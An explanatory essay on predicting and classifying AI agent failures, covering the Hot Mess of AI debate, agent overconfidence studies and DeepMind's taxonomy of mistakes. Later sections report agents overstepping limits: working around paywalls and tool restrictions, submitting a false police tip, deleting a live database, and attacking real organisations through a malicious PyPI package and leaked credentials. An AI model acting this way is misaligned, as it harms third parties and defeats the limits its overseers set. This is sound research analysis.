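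José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia and Cambridge, and his colleagues developed ADeLe, a method for rating what each question demands. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. Most scales measure a type of reasoning or knowledge, and each runs from 0 to 5 or more. For example, a puzzle about what a character falsely believes might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model assigned these ratings and a separate rating for how hard the answer is to guess.

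The same scales describe an AI model's abilities. Its ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the question demands level 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. Comparing the levels in this way gives a reason for the failure, which a probability alone would not.

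The researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to estimate, from a question's 19 ratings, the probability that a given model would answer correctly. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's text instead. One was a language model trained for the purpose, and the other used averaged word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meanings of words. The table gives each predictor's discrimination, averaged across 15 AI models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

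| Predictor | Questions like those in training | New kinds of task | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

All three do well on familiar material, but the word-embedding predictor is no better than chance on new benchmarks. It probably learned which benchmarks a model does well on rather than what makes a question hard. The ratings transfer better, with a calibration error of about 4% on new benchmarks.

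Suppose that a fifth of tasks fail, and that the forecasts for tasks that succeed and tasks that fail follow bell curves of equal width. Checking the fifth of tasks with the lowest forecasts would then catch about 57% of the failures if discrimination is 0.84, and about 45% if it is 0.75. Checking a fifth at random would catch 20%.

The predictor lost the most accuracy on reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, its discrimination fell from 0.85 on familiar questions to 0.71 on new benchmarks. For GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks covered too few combinations of demands and had too few questions that were hard enough for the best models to get wrong. If they are right, the same questions would be even less useful for predicting the failures of today's models, which are much stronger than o1.

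Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary written after the study was published in *Nature*, gives a more optimistic figure of about 88% accuracy for forecasts of how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will perform on new tasks. This seems to confuse discrimination with accuracy. In the 2025 version of the study, the discrimination scores for these two models were 0.88 and 0.87, and only on questions like those in training. A discrimination score of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of the forecasts are right.

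Few of the benchmarks tested agents, so it's unclear how well the method would work for jobs with many steps. It gives one forecast per question, so it can't predict which of two runs on the same question will fail. The forecasts may not even transfer between similar tasks. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's performance varied greatly between prediction tasks built from the same dataset. A model's good record in a subject is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on a new task in that subject.

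### When a warning can be trusted

An agent's confidence estimate is part of its output, so it can vary between runs and may depend on how someone asks for it. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. After a coding agent attempted a task, a second agent built on the same model reviewed the result and estimated the chance that it was correct.

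| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after the task | Discrimination before the task | Discrimination after the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were badly overconfident. Estimates made before the task, from the instructions and existing code alone, seemed slightly better at distinguishing successes from failures than those reviewers made after seeing the finished work. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassured the reviewers. But with only 100 tasks, none of the differences was statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that seeing the finished work did not clearly help.

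Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct. A reviewer asked to find problems noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the required information, and gave it 25%. The fix failed. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-hunting prompt lowered estimates by almost the same amount for good and bad solutions, so it made the model more cautious without making it better at spotting failures. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-hunting. Miscalibration is therefore fairly easy to repair if there are past results to learn from. However, a correction that only rescales the estimates can't improve discrimination, because it leaves their order unchanged.

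Estimates of success made partway through a task could in principle let an owner stop a failing run early. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell during 97% of Claude's runs, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend on different programming tasks: all the Claude Sonnet models they tested became more overconfident as they worked. The studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so their results don't contradict each other, but together they suggest that a change in confidence during a run is, by itself, weak evidence of whether the run is going well.

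Evidence that failures can be predicted partway through a run can be misleading. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), which studies agents that report their confidence at every step, warns that scores pooled over many steps mix foresight with the effects of task length and difficulty. For example, if failing runs tend to be longer, an agent whose confidence simply dropped a little at each step would appear to foresee its failures.

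Agents may also use their own confidence to decide which tasks to attempt. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that each model could complete about half. The models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success, but those estimates were too high. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began declining about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost nothing.

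Before relying on a warning, an owner would need to check it against actual results on the same kind of task, with the same prompt, and at the same point in the run. Agreement between models cannot replace this check. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models before each task whether it would succeed, all three gave the same answer in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

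The timing of a confidence score matters most when an action can't be undone. The scores in the Princeton tests came after the agent had finished, which is too late if it has already sent a payment to the wrong person. The best discrimination Kaddour and colleagues measured for confidence scores given before a task was 0.64. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, if a fifth of tasks fail, an owner who checked the fifth of tasks with the lowest advance confidence would catch only about a third of the failures.

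## Whether errors are random or systematic

A failure is easier to plan for if it happens the same way every time. If a bathroom scale always reads 3 kg too heavy, its owner can subtract 3 kg. If another scale reads 3 kg too heavy half the time and 3 kg too light the other half, no single correction works, though the average of many readings will be about right. Statisticians call the first kind of error bias and the second variance.

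The same distinction might help forecast how advanced AI will fail, because misalignment would presumably cause consistent errors, while unreliability would cause scattered ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided the errors of several language models into these two kinds in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. The title refers to the idea that an AI system's behaviour may be too muddled to serve any goal.

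### The bias-variance split

If a system's output is a number, its average squared error over many runs has two parts:

average squared error = (average output − right answer)² + average of (output − average output)²

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Both bathroom scales have an average squared error of 9, which is all squared bias for the first scale and all variance for the second. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second.

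Suppose a question has only two outcomes, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If a model is right with probability p, its average output is p. Its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), which add up to 1 − p, the chance of a wrong answer. Error-incoherence is therefore p(1 − p)/(1 − p), or p.

| Chance of a right answer | Total error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
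|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

In this case the measure only reflects accuracy. The first and last models have the same variance, but the first scores nine times as high because it has much less error of other kinds.

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in error-incoherence when it is measured over many questions. Hägele and colleagues calculate it by dividing the total variance across all the questions by the total error. In the earlier comparison of two agents with 80% accuracy, agent A, which has the same chance of success on every task, has an error-incoherence of 0.8. Agent B, which always fails the same two tasks, has an error-incoherence of 0. When every outcome is a pass or a fail, error-incoherence cannot exceed accuracy, and the two are equal only if the agent is equally likely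 to succeed at every task. This limit applies to the paper's coding results, because they come from automatic tests that a program either passes or fails.

On multiple-choice questions, error-incoherence depends on how the wrong answers are distributed as well as on accuracy. With four options and squared error, a model that is right 10% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.1 if it always makes the same mistake, and 0.4 if its mistakes fall evenly on the other three options. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the figures are 0.90 and 0.93, so accuracy still accounts for most of the result.

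The paper's main measure for multiple-choice questions uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far one set of probabilities is from another. Hägele and colleagues asked the leading models to give a probability for each option, so the measure is no longer tied to accuracy. On a question with two options, a model that gives the right one a probability of 0.8 on every run has an error-incoherence of 0. A model that alternates between 0.95 and 0.6 scores about 0.39, although both models always favour the right answer.

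The link returns if a model answers with a single letter. The KL error of a mistake would then be infinite, so the paper replaces zero probabilities with a tiny number. With that replacement, error-incoherence is close to 1 on any question where a model's answers vary but the most common one is right.

### What the experiments covered

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. These models all date from 2025 and are well behind the best current ones. The tests included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and SWE-bench (real software problems for an agent to fix).

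Each question had at least 30 answers. For GPQA and MMLU, these came from running ten prompts, each with different worked examples, three times each. The variance therefore includes both inconsistency between identical runs and some sensitivity to the prompt, which is a matter of robustness.

The paper also used questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every run, though Hägele and colleagues chose this example because it was among the most variable. In a version without answer options, they converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how spread out the replies were. These open-ended questions have no single right answer to measure bias against, so this test can show that variance rises but not that it makes up a larger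 share of the error.

### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

In all the models and tests, error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions. When Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model usually reasoned about them, variance made up more of the error on questions with longer reasoning.

Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, Hägele and colleagues divided each question's runs into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was considerably higher in the half with more reasoning. They found the same for coding when they divided the runs by number of actions.

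The link between error-incoherence and accuracy cannot explain this result. Accuracy was lower on the questions with longer reasoning, so error-incoherence would have fallen if it merely tracked accuracy, but it rose. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding, which seems right.

The cause is less clear. Hägele and colleagues suggest that small deviations accumulate over a run unless something corrects them. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) supports this with a study of 11 model families. Successful runs of a task tended to use tools in similar ways, and agents capable of the task sometimes drifted away from this pattern and failed. The drift was gradual rather than caused by one early mistake. The analysis assumes that differences between runs of the same task are purely random.

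*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, posted on the forum LessWrong, offers a different explanation for why longer reasoning and scattered errors go together. A long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one can. That would be a property of the questions and hold for any model, so the critique questions whether the pattern reveals anything about the models.

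The paper also gives reason to doubt that reasoning itself causes the scatter. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps a model reasons for unusually long on a particular run because several answers look plausible, and this also causes the scatter.

Many mistakes are systematic. A model that has learned a wrong fact or misunderstood a rule may give the same wrong answer every time. A commenter on LessWrong overlooked this in calling the finding obvious on the grounds that harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes are random. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) examined questions on which a model's most common answer was wrong, and found that the wrong answers often agreed with one another, especially in reasoning models. This shows that reasoning models can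 be consistently wrong, but not what share of all errors are systematic, because choosing questions this way favours systematic errors.

### Larger models

The evidence on how model size affects error-incoherence is mixed. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on both easy and hard questions. They had lower error-incoherence on the easy questions but slightly higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's larger Llama 3 models did not have higher error-incoherence on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

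The slight rise may partly reflect the link between error-incoherence and accuracy. Accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions, and the Qwen3 models seem to have answered with single letters. If a larger model gets a question right 40% of the time and a smaller one 10%, the larger model will probably have higher error-incoherence even if their mistakes are otherwise the same.

Hägele and colleagues found a clearer trend in small models that they trained to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was shaped like a long, narrow bowl in four dimensions. A conventional optimiser descended it in steps of fixed length from 20,000 starting points, and the models learned to predict each step. The trained models, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, then took 2,048 steps of their own from each of 4,096 starting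 points. Larger models finished closer to the lowest point. As model size increased, bias shrank much faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

This experiment provides little evidence about variation between runs, because the models ran at temperature zero and the variance came from comparing different starting points. A model that always made the same error from a given starting point would still have high variance if it made different errors from other starting points.

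The remaining evidence is a survey in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who is also one of the paper's authors. The survey involved 14 scientists, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well an entity's behaviour fits a single consistent set of goals. Within each category, entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the second.

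Sohl-Dickstein describes this as a pilot experiment and notes that coherence rankings varied widely between people. People may also find it harder to recognise the goals of smarter creatures. A crow might be just as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people understand fewer of its actions.

In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected that the paper's abstract emphasised the cases where larger models were more incoherent, although in most experiments size made no difference or reduced incoherence. A co-author of the paper replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three settings showed a clear rise. But those two, the survey and the optimiser experiment, did not measure how a language model's answers vary from run to run. The revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence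 and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which is a fairer summary.

### Averaging several answers

Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n but does not change the bias. For the model in the table that is right 90% of the time, averaging nine answers cuts the variance from 0.09 to 0.01 and the total error from 0.10 to 0.02. For the model that is right 10% of the time, it cuts the total error only from 0.90 to 0.82.

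Hägele and colleagues confirmed this using 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question. When they averaged up to 32 answers at a time, the variance fell roughly as the formula predicts and the bias stayed the same. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) similarly found that when models judged their own answers, extra computing steadily reduced the variance but some bias remained. Averaging is harder for agents because they usually can't undo their actions and try again.

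### Newer agents

The Princeton results give a rough idea of how errors divide between random and systematic in more recent agents. By the (1 − C)/4 formula, the top-ranked agent's corrected consistency implies an average variance of about 0.05. Its total error is about 0.25, so its error-incoherence is only about 0.2. The seventh-ranked agent, which is the least consistent, has an error-incoherence of about 0.3.

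By this measure, most of the error in those tests was systematic, because the agents kept failing the same tasks. The figures for random error would probably be higher if all the agents had run at ordinary temperatures. The measure also counts any two failures at a task as the same, even if the agent did something quite different each time.

*ScienceIDE* (2026) tests agents on scientific programming, with three attempts at each of 85 tasks. A Gemini agent had mixed results on 33 tasks, and an agent called Astra on only eight. Fewer mixed results do not necessarily mean lower error-incoherence, which also depends on how often each agent fails.

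*Memphis* (2026) describes systematic failures in a long task. An agent called Sol attempted several versions of a simulated job in three rounds of testing. In all three rounds, it gave up looking for lights in one version and improvised stands in another. Improvised stands had also accounted for most of its failures in an earlier simulator with different code, which suggests that the weakness lay in the agent rather than the simulator. Long tasks may well increase random variation, but agents can still repeat the same mistakes in them.

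### The prediction of industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Their blog post gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They argue that language models do not naturally pursue a fixed objective, and that training them to do so takes considerable effort.

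The prediction does not hold when developers train a system towards a badly chosen objective, for example by rewarding a coding agent for passing tests that it can pass by cheating. The error would then be systematic, and better training would only make the system pursue the bad objective more effectively. Hägele and colleagues believe their own tasks had no serious problem of this kind. They worry that such errors would come to dominate as other errors shrink, and recommend giving higher priority to research on badly specified objectives. The accident scenario therefore applies only when developers have specified the right objective, and the experiments do not indicate how often they will.

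### Whether scattered errors rule out a wrong goal

The original paper called its measure "incoherence", and RobertM objected that readers could confuse this with the ordinary meaning of the word, which describes an agent that has conflicting aims or undermines its own plans. By the paper's measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent, even though it would hardly ever make a mistake. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

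One author accepted that the word had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact description of what they had studied. The paper and blog post now use "error-incoherence" and "error incoherence". The abstract of the conference version of *The Hot Mess of AI* states that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, whereas the revised abstract applies this only to their failures. The blog post used to claim that "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence", and now claims only that scale doesn't imply more coherent errors. However, the prediction of industrial accidents remains in the abstract.

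The new term is clearer, although researchers' usage still varies. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which studies whether models' probability judgements are consistent with one another, uses "incoherence" for contradictions that persist when the question is reworded and "instability" for answers that scatter.

The change of name does not settle whether it is reassuring when variance makes up a high share of a model's error. RobertM sees no reason to conclude that such a model would not pursue harmful goals. The author who replied considered it a much better position to be in, because any unintended goal would probably differ between runs and over time. Another commenter supported this view, arguing that a highly capable system with a wrong objective would know the best way to achieve it and would do the same thing each time, unless acting at random worked just as well. Its failures would therefore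 be consistent, so scattered failures are some evidence that a system is not of this kind.

But an aim can be constant while its effects vary. Suppose a coding agent secretly breaks one of ten automated tests on every run, choosing which one at random. Each test passes 90% of the time, so the agent's error-incoherence is 0.9, although it sabotages the program every time. A commenter on RobertM's post also pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to vary one's moves unpredictably, which would count as noise under this measure.

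Coherence in the ordinary sense also requires consistency across different tasks. Error-incoherence compares runs of the same task, so it could miss a goal that connects an agent's behaviour in many situations. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent can repeat itself reliably on one task and still lack a consistent strategy across tasks.

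Even a muddled system could be dangerous if it were powerful enough. A reader of the 2023 survey observed that people have far more confused aims than amoebas do, yet routinely kill them with soap and bleach. Sohl-Dickstein had acknowledged a similar possibility, that smarter entities might be less coherent but still more effective. For example, if a system's abilities grew tenfold while the share of them it applied to its goal halved, it would be five times as effective.

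### Goals that tests do not reveal

Measuring error-incoherence requires a known right answer, because bias is the distance from that answer. RobertM argues that the paper therefore leaves out the most worrying case, a system that behaves well during testing to hide its real aims. A co-author replied that such a system fits the framework, because it would consistently produce an outcome its developers did not want.

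The reply is right about how to classify such a failure, but not about whether the experiments could have detected it. A system that answered correctly throughout a test and acted on another aim only later would add nothing to the measured bias. Any remaining errors would be ordinary mistakes, which might well be scattered. The blog post acknowledges that the need for clear targets limits what the method can measure about hidden objectives.

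The tests also provide little evidence about goals because most of the errors they recorded probably had other causes. For example, a model that chooses the wrong answer to a chemistry question has usually made a mistake in chemistry. RobertM makes the same point about the optimiser experiment, where the smallest models were heavily biased because they couldn't follow the right path. The safety questions come closer to measuring goals, but they record a model's answers about what it would do, which may differ from what it does.

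The results are therefore good evidence that the models' mistakes on these tests became less consistent as their reasoning got longer, but weak evidence about whether a much more capable system would pursue a wrong goal. The author who replied to RobertM gives the results more weight, arguing that trends measured in small systems have often continued in larger ones and are a better guide than thought experiments. However, the trend with model size was inconsistent, and a trend in mistakes on science questions would also have to apply to pursuing a wrong goal, which is a different kind of failure.

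### Three kinds of failure in one measure

Another criticism on LessWrong is that error-incoherence mixes failures with different causes. An agent may have the information it needs early on but no longer use it by the time it acts. For example, a coding agent might read that a database is live and then, thousands of tokens later, delete it as if it were a test copy. An agent may also miss a danger that one more search or question could have revealed. Or it may take the relevant information into account but make the wrong choice because its training gave it poor priorities.

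Only the third kind resembles misalignment, but all three can produce both scattered and consistent errors. An agent that never checks whether a database is live has a systematic fault, but it will do harm only on runs where the database is live.

The critic proposes distinguishing the three kinds of failure by rerunning failed tasks. If repeating the crucial information just before the decision prevents the failure, it was the first kind. If encouraging the agent to ask for more information prevents it, it was the second kind. Failures that survive both changes are the third kind. The critic expects the first kind to account for most of the rise in error-incoherence with longer reasoning, but has not run the test. Each rerun would need to be repeated many times, because an agent that fails on only some runs might succeed on the next one without any change.

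## Whether unreliability is a safety problem separate from misaligned goals

A wrong answer from a chatbot does no harm until a person acts on it, as the Air Canada customer did when he bought his ticket. An agent acts by itself, so its errors can do damage directly. The amount of damage depends largely on the agent's surroundings.

### How an error becomes harm

Suppose a refund agent misreads one request in a thousand. If it only drafts refunds for a clerk to approve, the clerk will catch many of the errors. If it sends the money itself, each error costs the shop a refund, which it may be able to recover. If it can also delete customer accounts and nobody keeps a backup, a misreading can permanently destroy a customer's record. The error rate is the same in all three cases, but the harm depends on what the agent has authority to do, whether anyone checks first, and whether anyone can undo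 the result.

Unreliability can also do more harm when a model runs as many copies. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a clerk who handles 1,000 requests a month makes about one mistake, while an agent that handles a million makes about a thousand. Clerks also tend to misunderstand different things, whereas every copy of a model has the same weights. If one copy misreads a redesigned order form, the others will probably misread it on the same day.

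Rabanser and colleagues combine the frequency and severity of harmful errors in a safety score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A violation is an act that breaks a rule, such as exposing personal data, and its severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a severe violation on 1% of tasks and an agent that commits a minor one on 4% of tasks both score 0.99, although most owners would much prefer the second agent. The formula suits harms that add up, like small overpayments, better than harms where a single event is a disaster.

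An incident in July 2026 shows how these conditions combine. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case. The police learned of this almost 12 weeks later, when Anthropic told them. They found the tip in the site's records, labelled as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. The model had access to live websites and no one stopped it from submitting the form, so it was mostly luck that no detective spent time on the tip.

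### Unreliable, misaligned or both

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts unintended actions by Claude models into four categories. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their web-fetching tool. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

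The false tip may have resulted from unreliability alone. Filling in a form is a reasonable example task on most web pages, and the model may have failed to account for the possibility that real detectives would read this one. Anthropic could test this by rerunning the task many times with a note that the form goes to the police. If the model then didn't fill in the form, the original failure was probably an oversight.

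Persistence is harder to explain as an oversight, because a model that gets around a paywall has detected the restriction and shown some skill. Although one could argue that nothing is wrong with the model's goals, since it is still trying to finish its assigned task, developers normally intend limits on how a task is done. Someone who asks an assistant to fetch a document does not intend the assistant to steal it. On that view, persistence is a form of misalignment, though a much narrower one than pursuing a secret plan.

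In one ambiguous case, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database against instructions. Rabanser and colleagues list this with two other incidents, in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation and a New York City chatbot gave illegal business advice. They describe all three as reliability failures by agents that had seemed capable in internal assessments.

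The deletion could have any of three causes distinguished by a critic of *The Hot Mess of AI*: the assistant was no longer using the instruction when it acted, it never checked whether the database was live, or it took into account both the instruction and the fact that the database was live and deleted the data anyway. Only the third would be misalignment. An investigator couldn't tell which cause was responsible from a single deletion, because calling an agent unreliable is a claim about what it would do on other runs. The investigator would need the full log and a copy of the database as it was before the deletion, and would then have to repeat the session many times with one thing changed.

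### Rerunning an incident with one thing changed

Anthropic ran experiments of this kind on three more serious incidents and published the results in September 2026. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises in which they had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they attacked real organisations.

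In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often referred to the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that description less than six weeks later, after its researchers cut the recorded transcripts at chosen points, edited the text, and let the models continue from there many times.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | Result in the reruns |
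|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added signs that the target was real | Took the harmful step about as often as before |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the host was on the public internet | Never took the original harmful step |
| Internal research model | Nothing | Stopped within ten actions 5.5% of the time |
| Internal research model | Replaced a real company's name with an invented one | Never stopped |
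| Internal research model | Inserted a thought that the situation was real | Always stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added clues that nobody had authorised the attack | Attacked significantly less often |

The worst case involved Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install their tools. Fifteen outside computers installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In reruns from just before the model committed to this plan, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which its reasoning mentioned that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. Not knowing that the target might be real therefore doesn't explain the behaviour, although telling the model outright that it was real did stop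 the upload by that route.

Opus 4.7 looks more like a case of honest error. In its reasoning, the model recognised that the target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. Clues to the contrary changed its behaviour. It was still reckless, because it almost never questioned the assumption.

The internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company's name, so it seemed to behave best. But when Anthropic reran the transcript from that point, the model usually carried on, so the original stop may have been luck. An investigator who looked only at the original run would have judged the model too favourably.

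Another experiment is difficult to classify as either unreliability or misalignment. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in its input, in 55% when one further turn of its own work followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. This is a failure of robustness, because a few lines of later text should not make the model less likely to follow an instruction, but it is also a failure to respect a limit set by the people in charge.

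Anthropic concluded that the incidents reflected two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task. This conclusion is more convincing than July's because it doesn't rest on the models' own explanations. But other language models graded most of the results, and the reruns began partway through transcripts in which the models had often already misbehaved. Anthropic was also judging its own products, though it has given METR access to conduct an independent investigation.

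### DeepMind's category of mistakes

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent AI from doing severe harm, and divides the risks into four areas. Misuse is harm that a user intends, and structural risks arise from interactions between many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault. The other two areas are misalignment, where the AI system knows that its developer would not want the harm, and mistakes, where it does not know this. In the paper's example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance, and causes a power cut.

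"Know" has a very broad meaning here. It covers a bias that a model has learned as a kind of instinct, and even the case where training has convinced a model that a harmful action is good. A model does not have to hide anything to count as misaligned. The category of mistakes is therefore smaller than it first appears, because many habits that look like carelessness could count as knowledge.

Mythos 5 shows how hard the test is to apply, because whether the model "knew" its actions could have real effects depends on which evidence one counts. When Anthropic paused the transcript shortly after the model had committed to the upload and asked about real-world effects, the model acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that there might be some. When asked at later points in the transcript, it almost never did. Separate copies of the model, shown the results of its actions one at a time, judged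 79% of those results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions.

Shah and colleagues leave AI mistakes out of the rest of their plan. They argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well when there is no adversary. It has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, they argue, and should prevent AI mistakes about as effectively. They recommend four precautions: making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, using "shields" that verify an action is safe before it happens, and introducing systems in stages.

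Shah and colleagues use severe harm to mean harm to humanity as a whole, so the deletion of a company's database would not qualify, whatever its cause. They acknowledge that human mistakes rarely cause severe harm partly because this threshold is so high. They argue only that mistakes are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe, so mistakes could still cause most of the everyday damage from AI.

The comparison with human mistakes is weaker, because safety practices for people rely on colleagues often noticing what one person has missed, and on people working slowly enough for someone to intervene. Copies of a model may all miss the same thing, and an agent can take hundreds of actions before anyone looks. Introducing a system in stages helps, since an error that affects every copy will probably appear while there are still few of them. But a company under commercial pressure may skip such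 precautions and put an agent in charge of something important before the agent is ready.

The definition of a mistake also requires the harm to follow from a "short sequence of outputs". Harm that an agent causes unknowingly over a long series of actions therefore counts as neither a mistake nor misalignment. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their four areas are not exhaustive, but this gap matters for agents because their tasks keep getting longer. The runs in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents each lasted 10 to 34 hours.

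### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

Engineers who study accidents in complex systems distinguish safety from the absence of errors. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has long argued that reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. For example, a refund agent that crashes on half its runs without sending any money is unreliable but fairly safe. If the agent instead reliably pays every claim as instructed, including the fraudulent ones, its owner will lose a lot of money.

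In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security company Trail of Bits, points out that engineers distinguish a system's requirements from its safety. A requirement describes what people want the system to do. Safety means preventing harm to people, property or the environment, including harm the system causes while doing exactly what its owners want. Khlaaf argues that alignment, or making an AI system follow human values, is one more requirement, so meeting it does not make the system safe.

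In her example, a self-driving car is required to get into the correct lane before a turn. A matching safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve sharply. A car could meet the first requirement perfectly and still cause a crash by cutting in front of someone.

Safety engineers begin with hazards, which are states of a whole system that can lead to harm in unfavourable circumstances. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, the hazard was a model with hacking skills, no misuse filters and an open internet connection. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Isolation would have worked equally well whether the model was unreliable or misaligned, so nobody would have needed to determine which it was.

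That is a strong practical argument for starting from hazards, but many barriers hold only against a component that does not try to get past them. A persistent model will look for another way to reach data behind a paywall. Mythos 5 used login details it came across during its task to get out of the exercise and onto the internet. Engineers who design a barrier therefore need to know whether the agent behind it will work around obstacles, which depends partly on its goals.

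Khlaaf's criticism applies to people who treat alignment as the whole of safety. Shah and colleagues do not, since their plan also includes monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if a model turns out to be misaligned.

She also warns against analysing AI with methods designed for hardware. A worn-out part fails at random, at a rate engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a particular cause in the design and only a design change will remove them. This is also true of language models, even though each token is drawn at random, because the probabilities come from the trained network. If a model gives a wrong dose on 5% of runs, chance decides which patients get it, but the 5% rate is a product of the design, just as an ordinary bug is. Replacing the model with a fresh copy, as one would replace a worn-out part, would leave that rate the same.

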